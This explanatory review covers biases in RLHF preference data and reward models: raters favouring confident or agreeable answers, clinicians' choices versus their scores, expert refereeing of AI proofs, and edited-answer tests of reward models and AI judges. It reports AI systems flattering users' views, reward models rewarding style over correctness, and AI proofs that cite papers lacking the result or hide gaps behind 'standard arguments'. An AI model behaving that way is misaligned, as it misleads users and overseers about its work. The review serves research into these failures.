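Trusting confident wording is reasonable if the wording is accurate. Zhou and colleagues told other participants after each question whether the chatbot had been right. When its confidence matched its accuracy, people made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. When some early answers were confident but wrong, people relied on those answers 73 per cent of the time. They also did worse than the first group in later rounds, after the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy again. A contractor who compares answers for training usually gets no such feedback.

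This experiment measured trust, which may differ from preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) later found a bias against hedging in reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

### Agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to measure the weight of agreement with other qualities held equal. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, collected from crowd-workers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ took the value +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie. The researchers then estimated a weight α for each feature in

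P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in reward written as a weighted sum of the labelled differences. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in comparisons kept aside for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72 per cent.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. A six-point change corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, so neither outweighed the other by much. A truthful answer that contradicted the user would win between 44 and 56 per cent of the time against an untruthful one that matched the user's beliefs, if nothing else differed.

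When Sharma and colleagues left out parts of the data or hid individual features, agreeing with the user remained one of the best predictors of raters' preferences, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one.

Controlling for truthfulness in this way is only as reliable as the labels. Suppose the answer that agrees with the user is correct in 60 per cent of pairs, raters always choose the correct answer, and the AI labeller identifies it 80 per cent of the time. Raters would then choose the agreeing answer in 86 per cent of the pairs where the labeller labels it as correct, but the other answer in only 73 per cent of the pairs where the labeller labels that one as correct. The analysis would attribute the difference to agreement, although the raters cared only about correctness. This matters less where raters know less than the labeller, as crowd-workers often would with GPT-4.

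The feature also covers more than sycophancy. An answer that gives a vegetarian a meatless recipe matches the user's preferences, and a good rater should reward it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions, including the claim that every non-constant polynomial has at least one real root. Crowd-workers, who could not search the internet, chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one a reward model had scored highest among 4,096 attempts. The results therefore measure how well people resist persuasive falsehoods, and agreement is only part of what made the answers persuasive.

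In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revised this account by considering whether the user's claim was valid. They used data from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (which records the choices of annotators in five countries). An AI judge rated the claim's validity and how far each answer agreed with the user. It matched the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 test cases.

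The gap in the table below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

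Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable answers weak. It looks weaker than it is because the answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable, it won 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The 59 per cent figure is close to the 60–40 preference in the toy model.

Some of this preference is clearly legitimate. In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues analysed, agreement had a much larger advantage when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy grows when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions. The main breakdown has no row for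 invalid factual claims, the category closest to a technical mistake.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) allowed for the other qualities of the answers but did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) did separate them, but did not hold length, tone or accuracy equal, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was better written, whether the user was right or wrong. They also point out that even justified agreement can cause trouble later, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to favour agreement in general.

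### Whether the labels record preferences

A rater's choice may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, and may give a different answer a few months later. They also form preferences on the spot, influenced by wording and order. Raters can also interpret the same instruction differently, since one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

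Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would overturn some close votes, but the inconsistency was also systematic, so collecting more ratings from similar people would not cancel it out.

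The opinion surveys concern judgements about values, and the paper accepts that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Frontier questions may more closely resemble the surveys, because a contractor who cannot tell which of two proofs is sound still has to choose one. Consistency tests would miss some problems, since a rater who always chose the more polished proof would pass them.

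Instructions also affect ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed errors more closely when crowd-workers had first gone through a list of possible errors. The weights that researchers estimate from comparison data may therefore change if the task changes.

Working conditions may also affect raters' choices, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have so far only proposed an audit of the effects of stress, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They expect stress to make raters favour emotionally intense, validating answers, which concerns tone more than technical accuracy. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who rank answers. Public datasets seldom record a rater's workload or what the rater had read earlier in the day, so the idea is hard for outsiders to check.

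### From choices to changes in a model

Even a perfect record of raters' choices could not show that training on them changes a model. For example, if raters dislike hedging but the model never hedges, training has no hedging to remove.

Comparisons between existing models are at best suggestive evidence that biases in preference data change how models behave. Zhou and colleagues found that two GPT-3 models that had not been through RLHF expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while a related model that had been through RLHF expressed certainty more often. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers earned similar quality scores. But these models differed in other ways too, and neither team could change the preference data while keeping the rest of the training the same. To show that a bias in the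 data causes a change in behaviour, researchers have to train copies of one starting model on preference data that differs only in that bias.

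## Expert raters and questions at the edge of a field

When raters cannot check an answer, one remedy is to hire experts. A cardiologist would reject the verapamil answer at once. In the toy model, expert ratings would give correctness more weight in the learned reward.

Expert ratings may still favour the more polished answer. Experts may not have time to check the answers, a problem that more paid hours would ease. They may know exactly what is wrong with an answer but be asked only which of the two they prefer, in which case a better form would capture what they know. Or they may lack the knowledge to judge because nobody has it yet, and only new research can supply it.

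### Doctors' choices and doctors' scores

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studies ratings from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians judge language models' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A score of −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure.

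For 5,168 comparisons, the data were complete enough to check each clinician's choice against that clinician's own scores. The researchers calculated two rates for each criterion. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer scored lower or the two answers tied.

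| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Choice matched the higher score, where scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 97% |
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 96% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 93% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For accuracy, the chosen answer scored higher in 61 per cent of comparisons and lower in 2.1 per cent, so it scored higher in about 97 per cent (61 / 63.1) of the comparisons where the scores differed. The figures for reasoning and uncertainty come from about 3,800 comparisons.

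Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the non-informativeness rates and the 19.8 per cent of comparisons in which the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion. Most of these cases are ties, and a doctor who finds two answers equally accurate has to choose on other grounds. When doctors saw a difference in accuracy, they almost never chose the less accurate answer. This is good evidence against the idea that polish makes experts disregard errors they have noticed.

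The agreement between scores and choices may be somewhat inflated, because a clinician who has already picked a favourite may score it generously on everything. The same clinician also makes the choice and gives the scores, so an error they miss affects neither. The study can therefore show whether doctors act on the faults they notice, but not how many they miss. Clinicians agreed less with one another about accuracy than about fairness or confidence, so different doctors probably noticed different things.

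Ties can still bias a reward model toward length. Suppose doctors choose the more accurate answer whenever they see a difference in accuracy, and the longer answer whenever they don't. A reward model trained on these choices will learn to reward length, even though no doctor put length above accuracy, and it may also favour longer answers in pairs that are not tied. When a question is harder to check, more pairs will look tied, so length or tone will decide the choice more often.

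### Splitting the signal three ways

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the doctors' choices from differences between the two answers. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each of three groups of features:

- safety, meaning the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness
- behaviour, meaning whether an answer refused to help or urged the user to seek further care
- surface, meaning length and, where available, the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness

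They measured each model's fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀, where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model and ℓ₀ that of a model with no features. A value of 0 means the features do not help predict the choices, and 1 means they predict every choice with certainty. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for safety alone, 0.588 for surface alone and 0.0002 for behaviour alone. The paper converts these figures into shares of 48.3, 51.6 and 0.1 per cent and concludes that surface features explain slightly more of the doctors' preferences than safety does.

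The shares add up to 100, but the groups of features they describe overlap heavily. The separate fits for safety and surface features add up to 1.139, while a model with every feature reached only 0.731. Adding the other features to the safety scores improves the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety scores and behaviour to the surface features improves it by 0.143. The remaining fit, about 0.41, could be attributed to either group. Doctors who score an answer as accurate usually also score it as clear and complete.

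It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature, because a rater has to know some medicine to notice that an answer leaves out a warning. In the verapamil case, that omission is the dangerous part of the answer. Length is the only feature in the group that can be measured without reading the answer, and the paper does not separate its contribution from those of the other two. The regressions also do not identify causes, because nobody edited an answer to see whether the rater's choice changed.

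Surface had the larger share in every specialty the paper lists, from 54 per cent in internal medicine to 66 per cent in urology. Elhassan and colleagues infer that expertise does not reduce the influence of fluent writing. Their data cannot settle this, because all the raters were clinicians. Researchers would need non-experts to judge the same pairs for comparison.

The winning answers were longer on average. About half of the ratings for long answers recorded a harmlessness failure, compared with 23 per cent of those for short answers. In the toy model, a negative correlation of this kind allows correctness to fall. But complicated cases may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Because a rater compares two answers to the same case, the correlation would need to hold within cases to count as evidence of a harmful trade-off.

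The rankings of whole models are harder to interpret than the contradiction rates, which come from pairs of answers to the same case. The models faced different cases because each specialty chose which models to test, and models that could read images more often faced difficult image-based cases such as heart traces. A higher failure rate may therefore reflect harder questions. The model that doctors preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2 per cent.

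### The reasons experts give

Experts seem to look for different things from ordinary raters. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees in fields such as biology, economics and law to compare long answers and explain their choices. The researchers then analysed 50 of the explanations alongside 50 from crowd-workers on an earlier project, WebGPT.

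The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd-workers 20 times. Experts gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times and crowd-workers 6 times. Xu and colleagues argue that judging completeness takes more expertise than a few retrieved articles can provide, which is another reason to doubt that completeness should be grouped with length. Crowd-workers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the field.

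Both groups most often gave ease of understanding as a deciding reason. The questions came largely from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the experts had good reason to value clarity. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much to explain their choices, which left more room to mention accuracy. People explaining their own choices may also leave out influences they were not aware of.

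The experts preferred an answer from GPT-3 to a popular human answer 62 per cent of the time. The figure was 90 per cent in economics and law but only 24 per cent in history, where the human answers were much longer. Where several experts judged the same pairs, their agreement ranged from fair in economics to substantial in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how much experts valued each quality, rather than to mistakes. Two economists can agree that one answer is more complete and the other clearer but still record opposite preferences, and the data used to train a reward model would show only the disagreement.

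### How long checking takes

The experts in that study reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), annotators spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. Most of them were computer science students judging answers about history, politics or biology, and they found correctness hard to assess even with access to Wikipedia. The experts had more knowledge and more time, so comparing the two studies cannot show which mattered more.

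Reviewing new research may take an expert days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

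They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in its data. When those failed, it concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called a huge leap. The agents had done the engineering well, and both reviewers were impressed by the literature searches and the hundreds of hours of computing the agents had managed. This competence could reassure a hurried reader, but the papers were weak in their choice of data and their conclusions.

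Kirgis and colleagues argue that ordinary blind review might miss such faults. Conferences often assign papers to people outside the exact field, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments without verifying every line. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The experiment does not test that argument, because the agents' papers did not also go to ordinary reviewers. The faults were not well hidden either. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", both papers broke the page limit, and AI reviewers that read the drafts raised many of the same objections. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in similar failures. These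 results show that well-informed reviewers can reject weak research, but because the papers were also badly written, they give little evidence about whether good prose would have misled the reviewers.

### Mathematicians who put correctness first

Proofs are a better test of this because some read well but are wrong. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to referee 39 proofs by four AI systems. The problems came from current research and had unpublished human solutions. Each proof went to two or three specialists, who did not know which system had written it. Each referee judged at most four proofs, all of the same problem, mainly during a two-day meeting.

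The organisers asked the referees to weight correctness most heavily. A correct and comprehensible proof was to receive "minor revisions" at worst, however poor its writing or citations. Under these rules, the referees separated polish from correctness fairly well. They passed a topology proof because its arguments were right, although they considered it far too long and unfit for publication. They rejected a readable proof about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) because it replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph and some irrelevant references.

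Across the 39 proofs, the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. In some proofs they wrote that a key result followed from "standard arguments", and in others they cited papers that did not contain the result. A rater who spot-checks such a proof will mostly find careful work. If a proof has 19 sound steps and one gap, checking three steps at random finds the gap only 15 per cent of the time. A specialist knows which step should be difficult and can save a great deal of time by checking it first.

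One proof, about a randomly disturbed equation, was presented as complete and unconditional. The step identified in the proof as key used a published result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere. All three referees rejected the proof. The editors remark that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. This comes close to showing directly that expertise matters, although no non-experts refereed the proof.

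The referees had advantages that preference raters seldom have. In their reports, they compared several AI proofs with the human one, which would be impossible for an open problem. They also gave each proof a separate verdict. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study spent only a few minutes on each pair of answers and overlooked many of ChatGPT's errors. The two groups differed in task, training, time and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

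### Errors that experts miss

It is harder to establish how often specialists miss errors in AI proofs, because somebody has to find the errors later. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released on well-known problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts later confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

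*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It found no surviving confirmed error in a principal result, but the assessments differed in depth and had only partly checked some of the proofs' dependencies. A theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake, so an expert who asks whether the conclusion is believable may approve a proof that an expert who follows every step would send back.

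Experts also miss errors in work written by people. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into a language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. The audits also found that seven of the published papers left out assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the theorem was false as stated. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review that found errors in 42 per cent of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems for testing AI systems.

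A missed mistake in an AI proof is weak evidence that polish hid it, because experts would have missed some mistakes anyway. A more useful test would compare how often experts miss mistakes in AI proofs and in human proofs of similar length and difficulty. The First Proof reports offer another way to measure how much experts miss. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) pooled the referees' comments on 16 of the proofs and counted 24 distinct errors in the 13 that were flawed. Comparing each referee's report with the pooled list would give a minimum for the number of errors that referee missed, since the list leaves out any error that all the referees missed.

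### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Some questions can't be settled by reading, however much of it an expert does. One First Proof submission on matroids relied on a supposed fact and cited two papers for it, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but concluded that finding one would take substantial work. They could therefore say that the submission had a gap, but not whether the claim was true.

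Research proposals pose the same difficulty because nobody has done the experiments yet. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), over 100 natural language processing researchers wrote project ideas and did blind reviews of ideas from people and an AI agent. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, with four or five reviews per project. Average scores out of 10, before and after the work, were:

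| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ones on every measure, but ended up scoring lower on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final gaps could be due to chance, but it's unlikely that chance explains why the AI ideas' scores fell further. Expected effectiveness, for instance, dropped by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ones.

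Reviewers' lack of knowledge explains part of the fall. Some reviewers of the proposals openly assumed that the method would work because they had no results to judge, and more time with the proposal would not have told them whether it did. Haste or inattention may also have contributed, since a reader who thought the plan through might have noticed other weaknesses that emerged later, such as missing comparisons with existing methods or high computing requirements.

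Not knowing the results would not by itself explain why experts were too hopeful about AI ideas but about right on human ones. Something in the AI proposals seems to have made them look better than they were, possibly their ambition. Six AI ideas promised evaluations by human participants, which the researchers who carried them out replaced with automatic scoring to save money and time. However, when Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores still fell much more for AI ideas. The drop in novelty scores may also point to a problem with the write-ups, because an experiment's result does not determine whether its method is new. Perhaps the write-ups made familiar methods sound new, and raters recognised them only after seeing them at work.

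The study cannot show whether preference training caused this appeal. The ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody compared them with ideas from the same model before such training. All the ideas were about ways to prompt a language model, and these may be easier to make sound original than, say, a new theorem. The people who carried out the AI ideas also spent about 19 fewer hours on them than those who carried out the human ideas, although reviewers rated the two groups' code equally highly and judged both groups about equally faithful to the proposals.

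In the experiment, finding out whether one idea worked took more than 100 hours of skilled labour, plus about 50 minutes from each reviewer. A company that wanted 10,000 comparisons between research ideas could not afford this and would have to train on first impressions, which were poor guides in this study. Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting tended to end up as the less exciting projects.

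### What a comparison leaves out

Even an expert with enough time and knowledge can report only what the rating form allows. In First Proof, all four systems failed on a geometry problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. One submission contained some real progress and a clear statement that it had not proved the result. Another cited a theorem equivalent to the answer from an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees could reject both and explain why.

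A careful expert would presumably choose the honest partial proof over the one with the invented theorem, while someone who wanted a finished answer might do the opposite. Either way, the comparison would record only which proof won, not that both had failed.

Recording only which answer a rater prefers loses some of the information in the clinicians' scores. A doctor could give both answers −2 for harmlessness and still have to choose one. More detailed rating forms help only as far as experts can put their judgement in writing, but a failing score is easy to record.

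Elhassan and colleagues used the doctors' scores to correct their preferences. They reversed a choice wherever the doctor had scored the chosen answer lower on accuracy or harmlessness, then ranked the models again. Several models changed places, although the new order still reflects the different cases each model faced. In the comparisons with complete scores, the rule could reverse at most about 6 per cent of choices. It leaves choices between answers with tied scores unchanged, and length or tone can still influence those.

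## Tests of reward models and AI judges with edited answers

Researchers can separate a preference for length or tone from a preference for content by changing one surface feature of an answer, keeping the content the same, and checking whether the score changes. The method suits reward models and AI judges because scoring another thousand pairs of original and edited answers costs little.

### How to change one feature

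Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and then rewrite its answers to exaggerate the feature. For example, a plain answer to why exercise is healthy might say that it helps to control weight and blood pressure. The jargon version might give much the same information by saying that regular exertion aids haemodynamic regulation and stimulates lipolysis in adipose tissue.

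Rewriting can also change an answer unintentionally, for example by making the wording smoother, and a reward model might respond to that instead of the feature being tested. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the exaggerated version again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites, because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

They report skew, the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the scorer's choice differs from the majority choice of three human raters. A skew of 50 per cent is not necessarily ideal, because people may have good reason to prefer a list. The standard is the answer people choose, which need not be the correct one.

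Online workers judged the answer pairs for four of the features. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, although they knew what the experiment was about.

### Results for five features

The four reward models had about 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and had all learned from Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Their average results were:

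| Exaggerated feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 45% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

The upper limit for length follows from the overall average, which was 39.4 per cent.

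Reward models differed most clearly from people on length, jargon and vagueness, and favoured lists no more than people did. People chose the longer version only about a third of the time, which suggests that some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons is a preference for the extra content.

The three AI judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people were evenly split. The sycophancy questions expressed opinions, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the result shows that the judges favoured answers that validated the user's opinion, but not whether they would accept technical errors.

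The miscalibration figures overstate the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16 per cent of the length pairs, after excluding ties. Most majorities were two to one, so even a reward model that perfectly predicted the average person's preferences would often disagree with the majority. The difference in skew is a better guide because it does not depend on predicting each vote. For length and jargon, the difference was 26 or 27 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to chance with about 90 pairs for each feature.

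Some edits also changed the content. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is hardly possible. In the paper's sample pair, only the longer answer recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions a stress hormone, so a preference for it could be a preference for that information. The vagueness pairs differ in content by design, since one answer explains a single point in depth and the other touches on many. The jargon result is the easiest to interpret because a plain sentence can be put into technical language without adding or removing a claim.

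### Traces in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons to look for the source of these preferences. When only one answer had list structure, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time.

On the edited pairs, however, people chose the jargon version only 21 per cent of the time. A likely explanation is that technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, and people choose those answers for the expertise. A reward model trained only on which answer people chose may learn to reward the technical terms instead.

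The researchers conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen on the edited pairs was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. But the imbalances do not explain every gap between the models and people. For length and vagueness, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as on the edited pairs, where people preferred the shorter answer. The reward models must have learned to prefer longer answers some other way, perhaps from the language models they were built on.

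### When the wrong answer has the better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favour style over correctness. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers, and the researchers identified which were correct using unit tests for code, answer keys for maths and human annotators for general questions. They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings.

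Comparing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine pairs. The styles match in three pairs, the correct answer has the richer style in three, and the incorrect answer has it in the other three. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher, so guessing would yield 50 per cent.

| Reward model | Correct answer richer | Same style | Incorrect answer richer |
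|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models, of which the Skywork reward model had the best overall average. When both answers had the same style, the log-odds of Skywork choosing the correct one were 1.08. A richer style on the correct answer added 1.01, and a richer style on the incorrect answer subtracted 1.22, so style mattered about as much as correctness. Style mattered more in maths and code. When the incorrect answer had the richer style, Skywork chose correctly only 28.4 per cent of the time in maths and 30.7 per cent in code. SOLAR, by contrast, did best when the correct answer was the plainer one.

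In an example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct answer that mentioned quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

RM-Bench's concise versions are summaries, which may leave out something useful. In the general questions, the correct answers shrank from an average of 351 tokens to 40. A rater could reasonably doubt a calculation with missing steps, so the benchmark probably overstates the effect of style alone. It is still a fair test of whether a reward model can recognise the correct answer despite a plain style.

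Scoring correctness separately may not solve the problem. Nemotron gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in maths and code.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on the comparisons used to train it. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models of the same type, each trained on a different dataset. The one trained on HH-RLHF had an average accuracy of 60.1 per cent, while the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes had 52.2 per cent. Models trained with DPO on the same two datasets did better, at 62.1 and 57.5 per cent respectively.

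### Answers as models usually write them

Polished wrong answers and terse correct ones may be less common in practice than in RM-Bench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models and AI judges on 1,865 prompts, most of which came from real users. Usually one of four answers is correct, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. Prompts in a sixth group have several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and test whether a reward model strongly prefers some of them over others.

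In the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score, 84.1, with 84.6 per cent on factual accuracy and 77.6 per cent in maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an AI judge, did best in maths with 89.8 per cent. Researchers were still using the benchmark a year later, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), and newer judges may well score higher.

The earlier Skywork model from RM-Bench picked the correct maths answer from four options 62.8 per cent of the time on RewardBench 2, but only 28.4 per cent of the time from two options in RM-Bench's hardest maths comparisons. The problems differ, but the gap suggests that style seldom works against correctness so strongly in ordinary answers. During preference training, the answers to a prompt also come from a single policy and tend to be similar in style, at least at first.

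Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of answer in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their collection, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from one language model, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The percentages below show how often each scorer chose the correct answer.

| Scorer | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Programming |
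|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 79% | 59% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AI judge) | 86% | 63% | 54% |
| Baseline that favours longer answers | 50% | 48% | 31% |

Length did not help identify the correct answer in maths and science, and the longer program was usually the wrong one. Even good scorers were not far above chance on the science questions, which are designed to be hard to answer even with a search engine.

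### Tone and the verdicts of AI judges

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four AI judges to compare several models' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The judges gave an overall preference and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models, overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

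These figures do not show that style caused the verdicts. The judges gave their overall and style preferences together, so one may simply repeat the other. Models with better style could also have been more correct, and the verdicts correlate highly with correctness as well.

An experiment with edited answers gives better evidence. The researchers altered every answer from the highest-scoring model and measured how much of its original score it lost:

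- 8 per cent when the wording became bland and repetitive
- 13 per cent when one important fact in each answer became false
- 63 per cent when the answers became as short as possible
- 96 per cent when the tone became sarcastic and irritating

The edits differed in size. Sarcasm can affect every sentence, while the factual edit changed one claim and left the rest correct. Severe shortening may also have removed useful material, although the instructions were to keep all factual claims. Still, the researchers altered a salient fact each time, for instance by changing "always" to "never", and a user who relied on it could be badly misled. The small loss from the factual edit could mean that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed the errors or that it noticed them and gave them little weight. A stronger judge might catch errors that GPT-4o-mini missed, but getting a judge to give errors more weight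 calls for different instructions.

A friendlier tone can also mislead reward models. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used HH-RLHF comparisons to test a small reward model before and after it was trained on that dataset. When they rewrote texts in a more positive tone, the trained version more often gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. The paper calls this misalignment, but it is a disagreement between a score and a human label, not harmful behaviour by a trained policy.

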